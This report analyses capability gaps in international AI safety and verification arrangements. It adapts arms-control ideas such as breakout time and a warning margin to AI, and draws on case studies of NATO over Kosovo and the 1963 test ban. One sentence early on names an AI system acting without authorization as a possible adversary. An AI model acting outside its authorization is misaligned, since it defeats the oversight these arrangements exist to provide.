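# Judging the risk from capability gaps in international AI safety and verification arrangements

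## When a capability gap becomes a risk

Some governments cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) by testing systems together, and some have begun to set up channels for warning one another when a system causes a serious incident. Researchers have also drafted agreements under which states would limit the training of frontier models, the most capable systems of the day, and check that the others comply. The participants in such arrangements are very unequal. A few states host the companies that build frontier models and most of the chips that run them, while others have a small technical staff and first see a new model when the public does.

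A capability gap is a difference between participants in what they can build, detect, decide or do that matters to the arrangement's purpose. For example, very unequal satellite coverage matters a great deal if two states must each find out whether the other is training a forbidden model, but it hardly matters if they have only promised to telephone each other after an accident. A gap becomes a risk when an adversary is in a position to exploit it. The adversary can be an outside state or group, a participant that cheats, or an AI system acting without authorization.

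### Partners and rivals

Some arrangements join partners against an outside threat, such as criminals who want to use a model for cyberattacks. A capability gap then weakens the common effort, because the less capable partner cannot do its share of the work or the adversary exploits its weakness. No partner benefits from this, so the stronger ones have a reason to lend staff, tools or access. The main open question is whether they can do so fast enough and without giving away secrets.

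In other arrangements, rivals check each other. An article in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and foreign policy, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance, and open to monitoring, any training run above a set amount of computing. Helping a weak verifier is much harder in this setting. The article draws on an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access a state uses to judge its rival's compliance can also show it where the rival is vulnerable. A monitor confirming the size of a training run may ask for chip inventories, network traffic and workload details, which could reveal how quickly the other state can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. So helping a weak verifier see more puts the inspected state at a disadvantage, which is probably greatest for the state with the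 most advanced industry to protect.

The size of the gap also affects whether rivals negotiate at all. According to the article, if a large lead in frontier AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the state behind might welcome mutual warning, but the state ahead would have no incentive to take part. An agreement is more plausible when neither side expects a small lead to last.

Governments can be partners and rivals at the same time. Voice of America reported that Washington and Beijing agreed in late September 2026 to establish a channel for dangerous AI incidents while they continued to compete for the technological lead. Because they are partners against a runaway system but rivals over chips and models, an analyst has to judge the same capability gap twice, once for each relationship.

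It also helps to distinguish what a participant could build from its ability to detect cheating and respond to it. Suppose state A can train a frontier model and state B cannot. If B has good satellites and informants, and can respond in a way that would hurt A, B can tolerate the gap, because A could not cheat for long or gain much by it. Now suppose B builds models almost as good as A's but cannot see into A's data centres. B's models would score far higher than in the first case, but B would be in more danger from A's cheating. The well-known estimates of who leads in AI, and by how much, compare only what developers have built.

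### Detection in time, and what follows it

The usual standard for judging detection comes from nuclear arms control. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States over intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s, called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation of the treaty's limits "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side the benefit. *FMCT Verification*, a New Paradigms Forum essay on a proposed treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, quotes this definition.

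Nitze's standard tolerates small breaches but requires that militarily significant ones be detected in time to respond. Some tolerance is unavoidable because, as the preface to Allan Krass's book on verification points out, total certainty is unobtainable. The question is then what scale of evasion would be militarily significant, and experts cannot settle that alone. The preface adds that disagreements about verification often conceal disagreements about whether arms control is desirable.

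For AI, the threshold for a significant breach will change over time. The computing used in a training run is the easiest thing to limit, but, as War on the Rocks points out, better algorithms change how much capability a given amount of computing yields, so a breach too small to matter one year could matter a good deal the next.

Two decades before Nitze, the strategist Fred Iklé objected that the arms control debate put great stress on detecting violations, when detection alone is not enough. His January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs* was titled "After Detection—What?", which Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* calls the fundamental question of compliance with arms control. In a passage quoted by The Foreign Service Journal (2009), Iklé argued that only "the political and military consequences of a violation" determine whether the violator gains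 in the end.

A year earlier Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had set out the reasoning in a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. The risk of detection will probably not deter a potential violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé looked for those consequences in four places:

- the reaction of world opinion;
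- the political reaction of the injured country;
- military measures by which the injured country restores the situation that would have existed without an agreement;
- military and political measures that go beyond restoration.

Restoration is the item on the list that is hard to apply to AI. A country that discovers forbidden missiles can build its own, but a country that discovers a forbidden model can restore the balance by resuming training only if it was already close behind. If it lacks the chips, staff or data, catching up may take years, so its weakness in building models also limits how it can respond to a violation, and it has to rely on sanctions, alliances or threats in some other field for deterrence.

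The 2009 article in The Foreign Service Journal turns these ideas into a test with three questions. Can the United States and its allies detect more than potential violators can hide? Does the treaty meet their needs, given the other parties' record and the consequences of a violation? Can they apply enough remedies in time to reverse the damage? An agreement is effectively verifiable under this test only if all three answers are yes. The questions are written for a strong state and its allies. A small state with no satellites and no means of retaliation could answer all three differently for the same treaty. A treaty can therefore be effectively verifiable for one signatory and not for another.

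### The warning margin

Nitze's standard compares two lengths of time, and one can write the comparison as a subtraction:

$$M = T_{\text{breakout}} - (T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{response}})$$

Breakout time, a term from nuclear safeguards, is the time from the start of a violation until the violator has the prohibited capability. Detection time is the time from the start of the violation until the other participants know about it. They then need time to decide on a response, and more time for it to take effect. The warning margin, M, is breakout time minus the time needed for all three steps. If M is negative, the response comes too late to deny the violator the benefit of the violation.

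Suppose a violator needs 12 months to train a forbidden model. The other participants take 3 months to notice, 4 to agree on a response and 6 to carry it out. Then M = 12 − (3 + 4 + 6) = −1, and the response arrives a month late. Warning time, the part of the breakout time left after detection, is 9 months, but agreeing on the response and carrying it out takes 10.

In practice, nobody knows these numbers exactly, so each term is a range. If breakout takes 9 to 15 months, detection 1 to 5, decision 2 to 6 and response 4 to 8, the midpoints match the example, but M can be anywhere from −10 to +8. An analyst who reports only −1 hides the possibility that M is well above or well below zero.

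Estimates of detection time deserve particular suspicion because detection depends partly on luck. Suppose inspectors have a one-in-three chance of catching the violation in any given month. They need three months on average, as before, but the rest of the schedule leaves them two (12 − 4 − 6 = 2). Their chance of catching it in that time is 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 per cent, so the response comes in time more often than not even though the average margin is negative. The chance that the violation stays hidden for half a year is (2/3)⁶, or about 9 per cent.

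As Iklé's list shows, the margin measures whether the participants can deny the violator its gain but omits what they can do to the violator afterwards. A state that expects heavy sanctions may refrain from cheating even where M is negative. How reassuring this is depends on whether the violator could still be punished once it had succeeded. If a forbidden model gave its owner a durable and decisive lead, punishment might be impossible, and the participants would have to rely on denial alone. If the lead were small and temporary, a late response could still deter. People who disagree about how much verification an AI agreement needs are often disagreeing about whether a successful violator could still be punished.

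### Five factors

Five factors affect whether a gap is dangerous. The grouping into five and the formula for the margin are this report's synthesis of work by Nitze, Iklé and the later writers, not an established method. Another analyst might group the factors differently.

| Factor | What to ask | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gap | How far do the participants differ in what they can build, detect and answer? | A lead in building shortens the leader's breakout time; poor sensors lengthen detection; weak means of reply lengthen response |
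| Warning time | How much of the breakout time remains after detection? | The time available for decision and response |
| Tempo | How fast do events, or the technology, move compared with the participants' decisions? | Breakout time shrinks while decision time stays as it was |
| Capability of the adversary | How well can it hide, and what could it do with its gain? | Detection takes longer, and the harm is greater |
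| Political fragility | How likely is a participant to leave, stop cooperating or block a joint response? | Decision takes longer, or no response comes |

The factors are not independent. Warning time is breakout time minus detection time, so it already depends on the size of the gap and the adversary's skill. It is listed separately because it is the time participants have to respond.

Small changes to the example show how each factor affects M. If the violator is a leading developer that needs only 8 months instead of the usual 12, M falls from −1 to −5. If the violator needs 12 months but a participant has to rely on its own poor sensors and takes 6 months to notice instead of 3, M is −4 for that participant. A better-equipped partner can bring M back to −1 just by agreeing to share what it detects. If a reluctant member delays a joint decision by 3 months, M is again −4, and the remedy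 is political. If one member can block the response permanently, decision time has no limit and earlier detection will not help.

Tempo affects more than one term. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every 4 months, it grows about ninefold during the 13 months that the participants in the example spend on detection, decision and response. The response they agreed on in month 7 may therefore no longer fit the situation in month 13. Months can also be the wrong unit, because an AI agent may need only hours to break into a computer network. A committee that meets monthly would then be hundreds of times too slow.

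The margin also does not measure how much harm a late response would allow, which has to be judged separately. If a response comes a month late, the participants may lose a month of commercial advantage, or an attack on a power grid may already have happened. Participants can tolerate a negative margin if the potential harm is small enough, but if it is large enough they will want a margin that stays positive at the pessimistic end of every range, which they may not have.

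### Best-shot and weakest-link tasks

The same difference between participants can be harmless in one joint task and grave in another, depending on how their contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed to practically important alternatives to economists' traditional assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of what community members contribute. The community gets the smallest individual contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule.

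Suppose three participants have capabilities of 10, 6 and 1. Their combined result is 17 if contributions add up, 10 in a best-shot task and 1 in a weakest-link task. If the strongest participant goes from 10 to 20, the best-shot result rises to 20 and the weakest-link result stays at 1. If instead the weakest goes from 1 to 3, the best-shot result stays at 10 and the weakest-link result rises to 3.

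Finding a dangerous flaw in a widely used model is close to a best-shot task, because one good laboratory can find it and tell the rest. It matters little if the others could not have found it themselves. Protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up, is a weakest-link task if several participants hold copies, because a thief needs only the worst-guarded copy. A capability gap of 10 to 1 is therefore tolerable for finding flaws but alarming for guarding weights, and the same arrangement may well include both tasks and involve the same participants in each.

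Best-shot tasks carry the risk of dependence on the strongest participant. If the strongest of the three participants leaves, the result drops from 10 to 6, and it drops further if the middle one has stopped investing because the leader was doing the work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted from theory that free riding would be least in weakest-link tasks, where one person's shirking spoils the result for all, and greatest in best-shot tasks. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. The result applies only loosely to governments, which differ from experimental subjects and have other reasons to keep up their skills. Still, it suggests that a harmless gap in a best-shot task may tend to widen, and that political fragility matters most in these tasks, even though the size of the gap seems least important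 there.

The best-shot rule fails between rivals. If one side detects a violation by the other, third parties may doubt its word, and a side with better sensors has no reason to lend them to the state it is watching. Each rival therefore has its own detection time and margin.

### How wide the gap in AI is

Analysts express an AI capability gap as a ratio, a lag in months, or a threshold that only one side has crossed. The choice matters because the same gap can look small in months and large as a ratio.

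Gaps in computing power and model performance can both be expressed as ratios. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an essay from autumn 2026, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have access to roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese counterparts. For performance, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gives each model a capability level and each test question a difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, in April 2026 and scored it at 800, against 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so the American model should succeed about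 93 per cent of the time on a task that the Chinese model solves half the time. CAISI also expresses the gap as a lag of about 8 months, which makes it sound much smaller.

Most published estimates measure capability gaps as a time lag. Many compare closed models, which users can access only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. The best open-weight models are largely Chinese and the best closed ones American, so people often read the figure as a gap between the two countries. But it measures how long a capability takes to become available to everyone, including outside adversaries.

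Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 4 months since January, up from 3 months in its October 2025 estimate. For each date, it takes the best open model and finds the most recent time when the leading model was not significantly better on an index that combines many tests. The lag grows to 6 months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch AI says 4 months may also be too low because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

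The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked only at cyberattack skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a single weakness, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4 months earlier. The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months before it. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the simulated networks lack active defenders. It also warns that its figures do not predict whether open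 models will repeat the large jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Later figures are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber skills as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware reported that the lag might widen to 9 months as the United States closed loopholes in chip rental and American companies made distillation (training one model on another's outputs) harder. This trade-press forecast deserves less weight than the measurements.

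Who chooses the tests matters at least as much as the date. DeepSeek's V4 model looked about 2 months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report, but about 8 months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which are private. The 8-month figure is more believable, even though CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and a developer cannot tune a model to private tests as it can to public ones. States that judge one another by published scores should expect errors of about 6 months.

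A lag can be converted to a ratio, and vice versa, if we know how fast the frontier moves. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months corresponds to a ratio of $2^{L/d}$. With a doubling time of 4 months, a 4-month lag is a factor of 2 and a 7-month lag is a factor of about 3.4. With a doubling time of 8 months, the factors are only about 1.4 and 1.8. The doubling time is uncertain and has been falling. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put it at roughly 8 months for cyber tasks. By mid-2026, both AISI and Anthropic were giving figures near 4 months, though for different sets of tasks.

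If the new doubling time holds for cyber tasks, the followers would be further behind in what they can do, even though AISI found that the cyber lag has narrowed in months. A lag of 6 to 10 months at the old doubling time is a ratio of 1.7 to 2.4, while a lag of 4 to 7 months at the new one is a ratio of 2.0 to 3.4.

The conversion also wrongly assumes that leader and follower move along the same curve independently. According to ChinaTalk's essay, the Institute for Progress estimates that 16 times the computing power should by itself give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but the observed lead is about 7. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 months for the follower. The essay suggests adding about 2 months to the observed lead, because American companies keep their strongest models internal for longer. If these estimates are roughly right, the lag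 depends partly on the follower's access to the leader's products, and it could change quickly without any new chips.

Ratios and lags are both poor measures of risk when the danger depends on crossing a threshold. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A defender of the whole network would learn little from the average number of steps completed and would want to know when a model first completes all 32. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns, and forecasts a Chinese equivalent within months. Until then, only one side has the capability, however close the two sides' scores are on everything else.

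None of these measures settles how large a gap a government will accept. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States should be before it slows down. They all wanted a larger lead, but none had a clear answer about how large. Qian argues that the answer depends more on perceived threats than on benchmarks. This can make an arrangement politically fragile, since a participant may withdraw over a gap it has misjudged.

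AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capability becomes available without safeguards. Publishing an open model violates nothing, so the lag is only a stand-in for breakout time, but the time defenders need can be subtracted from it in the same way. Suppose defenders learn of a new capability at once, take 2 months to agree on priorities and then need 4 months to repair their systems. A 7-month lag leaves them a month to spare. With a 4-month lag, they finish 2 months after the open model's release, when its weights can no longer be recalled.

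## NATO over Kosovo, 1999: gaps between allies in one operation

Between 24 March and 10 June 1999, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) bombed Yugoslavia to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the violence of Serbian forces against the ethnic Albanians of Kosovo. All 19 NATO members at the time supported the campaign, Operation Allied Force, and 13 sent aircraft. Some American and European officials expected Milosevic to give in after two or three days. He held out for more than two months, and the allies flew over 38,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft).

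The allies were working together against an outside adversary, and the United States was far more capable than the rest. The gap made the campaign slower and less secure, but NATO still got its terms.

### What the United States provided

The military analyst Anthony Cordesman estimated the American share of the effort in 1999. His figures, which Larson, Lindstrom and colleagues (2003) quote in *Interoperability of U.S. and NATO Allied Air Forces*, a RAND study, are these:

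| Part of the campaign | American share |
|---|---|
| All sorties | over 60% |
| Strike sorties | 53% |
| Munitions dropped in strikes | over 80% |
| Precision-guided air weapons | over 80% |
| Support sorties | 71% |
| Electronic warfare by dedicated aircraft | over 90% |
| Advanced intelligence and reconnaissance | over 90% |
| Cruise missiles | over 95% |

The United States' allies flew almost half of the strike sorties but dropped less than a fifth of the munitions. Britain, for example, flew nearly 10 per cent of the strike sorties and dropped about 4 per cent of the munitions. Counting only strike sorties would make the gap look much smaller than it was.

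Precision mattered because governments feared civilian deaths. *European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001), another RAND study, reports that only the United States, Britain and France sent aircraft that could deliver precision-guided weapons. The British and French relied mostly on laser guidance, which works badly through cloud, and the weather was often poor. American B-2 bombers dropped 656 satellite-guided bombs, which cloud does not affect. Over the campaign, unguided weapons outnumbered precision weapons by almost two to one, yet precision weapons made 70 per cent of the confirmed hits. Precision weapons therefore made roughly four and a half times as many confirmed hits per weapon as unguided ones, though some of the difference may come from the choice of targets. Dutch F-16s could fly at night but carried no precision weapons, so they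 had less and less to do at night as the rules on civilian harm grew stricter.

In the first days, most allies could not strike. Klaus Naumann, the German general who chaired NATO's Military Committee, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Why the Allies Can't Keep Up* that NATO did not at first allow manned aircraft into Yugoslav airspace. Only the United States and Britain had cruise missiles to use instead.

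The gap in support aircraft was even wider. At the operation's peak, the United States had more than 170 refuelling tankers and the Europeans had about 13. Refuelling made up 21 per cent of all sorties, more than any other task, because pilots had to wait in the air for breaks in the cloud or for confirmation of a target. France and Germany flew 37 per cent of the unmanned reconnaissance sorties but less than 10 per cent of the flying hours. One of the drones they used, the CL-289, could fly for only half an hour.

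These gaps were already evident in 1995, when the United States released 622 of the 708 precision weapons used in NATO's bombing of Bosnian Serb forces. The allies then had about three and a half years to address them before Kosovo.

### Workarounds and their price

Larson and colleagues use "workaround" to mean a short-term and usually incomplete fix for a problem with interoperability, the ability of forces to exchange services and work together effectively. NATO's commanders used several workarounds in the Kosovo operation.

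NATO assigned tasks by ability. Fighters that could not bomb accurately, or could not fly at night or in bad weather, patrolled the sky against Yugoslav aircraft. These patrols made up about 16 per cent of all sorties, although the Yugoslav air force no longer mattered after the first week. Peters and colleagues contradict themselves on whether Europeans or Americans flew most of the patrols. The patrols had little military value, but they let every government that wanted a combat role have one. Other allies had a speciality that NATO needed. Germany and Italy flew only 8 per cent of the sorties against air defences but fired over 35 per cent of the munitions used in that task, mostly missiles that home in on radar. Dividing the work this way meant heavy use of a few scarce types of aircraft, nearly all of them American.

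Secure communication was harder to divide among the allies. NATO's network for secret data could not handle the volume of traffic. It carried 64 kilobits per second, so a ten-megabyte file took about 21 minutes to send. American officers printed out target lists and the daily air tasking order (the schedule of who flies where) and carried them by hand to their allied counterparts, who typed them into their own national systems. This kept the contents secret but was much too slow for mobile targets.

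Some allied aircraft had no secure radio, and British and American secure systems were incompatible, so crews sent positions and target coordinates over unencrypted radio. The Serbs listened in, and units that heard an attack coming sometimes had time to hide.

The United States also kept its most sensitive operations out of NATO's channels by issuing a second, US-only tasking order for stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. American commanders did not trust the alliance to keep secrets, and a French officer at NATO headquarters had been arrested in 1998 on suspicion of leaking plans for Kosovo. A tasking order is supposed to list every flight. Because flights were split between two orders, American aircraft appeared without warning on NATO radar screens. The French defence ministry complained afterwards that the United States had run part of the war outside NATO. Even when the United States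 wanted to share intelligence, it often reached the British late because relabelling it from "U.S. Secret" to "NATO Secret" took so long.

### Why the gaps did not lose the campaign

The Pentagon's after-action report, which Larson and colleagues quote, concluded that the gaps had kept NATO from operating at its best and would seriously affect the alliance over the long term. It did not claim that the gaps had endangered the outcome.

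The main reason is that the Americans could usually do whatever an ally could not. NATO had more strike aircraft than approved targets, so when an ally could not fly a mission because of darkness, cloud or a lack of suitable weapons, commanders gave it to an American crew, and the campaign suffered little. Hitting a fixed target was close to a best-shot task, in which the result depends on the most capable member. Peters and colleagues warn that the campaign is therefore a poor test of the European air forces, because they never had to sustain a fast, intense war. The slow pace also held back the Americans.

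NATO also had time to prepare. Its planners had been working on the air campaign since the previous autumn and had gone through some 40 versions. The allies had trained together for nearly 50 years, and they chose the day the bombing began. But they prepared only for what all of them could accept. American officials and NATO's supreme commander, General Wesley Clark, feared that members would withdraw their support for any strikes if they had to contemplate a long war, so NATO deliberately made no plans for what to do if the campaign's three phases failed.

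The people of Kosovo had far less time. In mid-March, intelligence estimates indicated that Milosevic could begin a campaign of ethnic cleansing within as little as a week. He accelerated it once the bombing began, and the early air strikes did not stop it. Against that danger, NATO's warning margin was negative, because its air campaign eventually forced Serbian forces out but too late to prevent the ethnic cleansing, as it was meant to. Capability gaps between the allies explain little of this, since the United States had itself favoured a short air campaign and ruled out ground troops.

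Serbian air defence crews hid their equipment and kept their radars off much of the time, following a doctrine that Yugoslavia had developed over 50 years for fighting a stronger air force. Many radars still worked at the end of the war, and NATO had to devote up to 30 per cent of the aircraft in each strike group to suppressing them. But the crews could not guide missiles while their radars were off, and NATO's strike aircraft flew in almost complete safety. The weaker allies could therefore take part without heavy losses.

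At first NATO did not need to find targets quickly, because nearly all of them were fixed and already on file. The gap between allies began to matter more when NATO turned to Serbian forces in the field, which moved and mixed with civilians. Some allies had no means of finding these forces quickly enough. NATO later claimed to have hit 93 tanks. General Michael Jackson, who led the peacekeeping force into Kosovo, put the number destroyed at about 14. The Americans also struggled with mobile targets, so better-equipped allies would have solved only part of the problem.

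### National vetoes

Political fragility limited NATO's use of its strength more than any other factor. When the bombing started, the alliance had 169 targets on file and had approved 51. To add one, officers proposed it to a targeting board, which passed it up to Clark. In the first weeks, it then went to the North Atlantic Council, where all the members sit, and to each government separately. Any government could veto any target for any reason. By June the file held over 976 targets, an average of about ten additions a day. The Pentagon estimated that more than 80 per cent of the targets NATO struck in the first four weeks were ones it had already attacked, largely because it had so few others to choose from.

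France used its veto more than any other ally. It refused targets in Montenegro, which it considered less hostile than Serbia. Lieutenant General Michael Short, who commanded the air campaign, complained that this left missiles and interceptors there that could threaten his crews. France also objected to striking certain power lines near a hospital, but agreed once the United States shared details of a secret weapon that would short-circuit the lines for several hours without destroying them. Secrecy between allies had therefore been an obstacle to the decision. A few times, pilots turned back in mid-flight because government lawyers had just ruled against a target.

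After some weeks the Council stopped reviewing individual targets, though member governments continued their own reviews. It never formally approved the third and widest phase of the plan. Instead, NATO's secretary general, Javier Solana, told members how he interpreted their discussion, and nobody objected.

The allies used a similar workaround for ground troops. NATO had publicly ruled out an invasion, which allowed Serbian forces to disperse and hide instead of massing to defend the roads into Kosovo. More than 90 per cent of Greeks opposed the bombing, and the German government thought that even discussing an invasion might break up its coalition. In May, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder promised to veto any invasion. So Clark asked for a larger peacekeeping force, of 45,000 to 50,000 troops, which would include core elements of an invasion force. Members had until 5 p.m. on 25 May to object,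 and none did. Meanwhile, engineers strengthened a road in Albania, officially for refugees, so that it could carry tanks.

Despite these delays, the Americans could not easily have fought without allies whose air forces did little. Italy flew only about 1,000 sorties, but it provided 17 air bases and housed 40 per cent of the aircraft, and Larson and colleagues find it hard to imagine the operation without those bases. Greece let American tankers fly from Crete despite opposition at home. Washington had also ruled out acting alone because allies had troops elsewhere in the region. Clark, Short and the regional commander, Admiral James Ellis, later told the US Senate that losing allied unity would have ended the campaign. They wanted a faster and heavier campaign but accepted a slower one to preserve that unity.

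### If one factor had been different

If the Europeans had owned as many precision weapons as the Americans, little would have changed in the first weeks, when approved targets were scarcer than aircraft. The Europeans would probably have gained influence, since Peters and colleagues report that the country that supplied most of the assets also dictated their use. Compatible encrypted radios would have made more difference to the fighting, because a single unencrypted transmission could give away an attack.

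The gap would have been much more dangerous if the Americans had been busy elsewhere. The US Air Force had 547 tankers, of which about a quarter were unavailable at any time. With 170 committed to Kosovo, 240 remained, which was 78 fewer than the 318 needed for a second war on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War. Peters and colleagues count 92 European tankers. If a quarter of these were also unavailable and 13 were already over Kosovo, 56 would have been left to cover the shortage.

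With less *warning time*, the Europeans would have contributed less. NATO's procedure for requesting forces was too slow to bring in more European tankers even in a 78-day war. If a crisis had given only a few days' notice, the alliance would have depended on whatever American forces were nearby and on the bases that governments had already agreed to open.

The hand-carried lists and national reviews would have caused more problems in a faster campaign. If Serbian columns had been advancing on an ally, NATO would have needed to strike targets within minutes or hours of finding them, and most of its partners' aircraft could not have received those orders securely. But an attack on an ally would probably have made governments less inclined to argue over individual targets such as bridges.

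NATO was perhaps most fortunate in the *capability of the adversary*. If Serbia had had longer-range air defences, allied aircraft would have had to fire from a distance or fly behind jamming aircraft, and every tactical jammer in the operation was American. Several types of allied aircraft also lacked equipment to identify themselves as friendly, and some had radios that Serbia could jam. In a crowded and contested sky, NATO might have had to send those aircraft home.

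A stronger enemy could also have attacked airfields. Serbia never struck the 59 bases in 12 countries that supported the operation. Peters and colleagues credit the air patrols with deterring a surprise raid on Italy, though this is hard to prove. Defense News' *US, Europe fly the same jets, but can't always fix each other's* (2025) reported on two later RAND studies of bases. Patrick Mills, who co-authored both, said that each country and base has to duplicate skilled maintenance crews and support, and that threats to airfields and the small size of most European fleets make this costly. He argued that most of this fragility would disappear if allies could service each other's aircraft. Air forces would need such arrangements before an attack, possibly before their governments had agreed to fight.

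The campaign was exposed to *political fragility*. Italy's government feared that its coalition would split over the bombing. If it had closed its bases, NATO would have had to find room for some 500 aircraft farther away. Longer flights would have required even more refuelling, which only the Americans could supply, so losing one ally with modest air power would have widened the campaign's most serious equipment gap. Greece's refusal to let an invasion force through also mattered, because the best supply route ran through the port of Thessaloniki. By 2 June the White House was prepared to consider invading without NATO's consensus. Milosevic accepted the terms the next day, so it is unknown whether the alliance would have survived that decision.

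### How NATO measures interoperability

NATO now grades how well forces work together on a scale from 0 to 3 (Deni, MacLeod and colleagues, *Measuring Interoperability Within NATO*, 2025). Forces at level 0 cannot operate together. At level 1, "deconflicted", they pursue a common goal in the same area but interact little. At level 2, "compatible", no technical, procedural or human barrier stops them working together. At level 3, "integrated", they share networks, procedures and a language.

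One force can rate at different levels for different tasks, and an overall average would hide those differences. The separate American tasking order over Kosovo would probably rate no higher than level 1, and perhaps lower on the days when aircraft appeared on allied radar unannounced.

Some members have built their own tools to measure interoperability. In the US Army's Interoperability Measurement System, trained observers answer questions on areas such as intelligence or command. Their answers are turned into a score for each area, with written notes and recommendations. The British Army developed a similar tool, then stopped for lack of resources. NATO still has no common tool and no standard format for the data it gathers in exercises, so it cannot reliably compare results between countries or over time. Its shared database of lessons relies on what participants choose to submit, and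 they mostly report problems.

Disagreement over the purpose of an operation is harder to score than differences in radios or doctrine. In the 1990s operations that Larson and colleagues studied, better equipment or procedures could not resolve it. They cite Somalia, where coalition members wanted different things and the chain of command could not cope when a helicopter went down. Deni and colleagues include trust and the authority to order a strike in what they would assess, but an exercise cannot show how a parliament will vote in a crisis.

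Deni and colleagues concluded that NATO may have to develop its own tool from scratch, despite the difficulty, rather than adopt the American one. NATO would also need to decide what level to aim for in each kind of operation. Forces delivering disaster relief may need only level 1 if they are not under fire, while Deni and colleagues assume level 3 for the multinational battlegroups facing Russia.

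## The nuclear test ban: unequal ability to detect a violation

In early 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year on its territory, the United States asked for seven, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty the three countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left them free to test underground. Unlike NATO's members over Kosovo, who could cover for one another's weaknesses, the two sides were rivals, and each had to find out for itself whether the other was cheating.

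The United States wanted inspections because underground explosions can be hard to distinguish from earthquakes. Both send waves through rock, which seismometers record thousands of kilometres away. By comparing arrival times at several stations, seismologists can work out where and when an event happened and roughly how deep it was, but identifying its cause is harder. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while in an earthquake rock slips along a fault, so an explosion usually produces weaker shear and surface waves than an earthquake with an equally strong compression wave. In a small event, background noise hides those weaker waves and seismologists cannot make the comparison. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 1963 that the US government believed the Soviet Union could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The newspaper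 added that recent advances in seismology made the insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

In a letter of February 1963, Arthur Dean, who had led the American delegation, explained how Washington decided how many inspections to request (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*). He recalled telling the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that the United States wanted one inspection for every five events that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year in their country, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists counted many more, so Washington would ask for up to 20. Dean then lowered the request to between eight and ten because instruments were improving. According to TIME's chronology, the American demand fell to seven in February 1963.

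No finding in seismology supports the ratio of one to five over one to ten. Suppose that 60 events in a year are unidentified, five of them are secret tests, inspectors pick events at random, and an inspection always exposes a test.

| Inspections a year | Chance of exposing one particular test | Chance of exposing at least one of the five |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 12 | 20% | 69% |

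Real inspectors would improve the odds by choosing the most suspicious events, but they would sometimes find nothing at the site of a real test. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but whether a 23 per cent chance of exposure would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain and what it fears, and seismologists have no special knowledge of either. War on the Rocks describes both quotas as political judgments about how much remaining uncertainty each government should accept. Dean also argued that a government with two or three inspections would never dare to use the last one, so it would really have only one.

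The two sides disagreed about how many inspections Dean had offered. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting what he took to be Dean's offer of a few inspections. Kennedy replied that Dean had spoken of eight to ten. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Dean blamed the misunderstanding on the lack of an interpreter at informal meetings. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow two or three inspections.

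### Two explanations of the failure

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains failures like this one by a trade-off between transparency and security. The inspecting state has to see enough to catch cheating reliably, but the inspected state must not reveal so much that its rival would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to keep the agreement. If reliable detection requires more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, the two states will not reach an agreement, even though both would have been better off with one.

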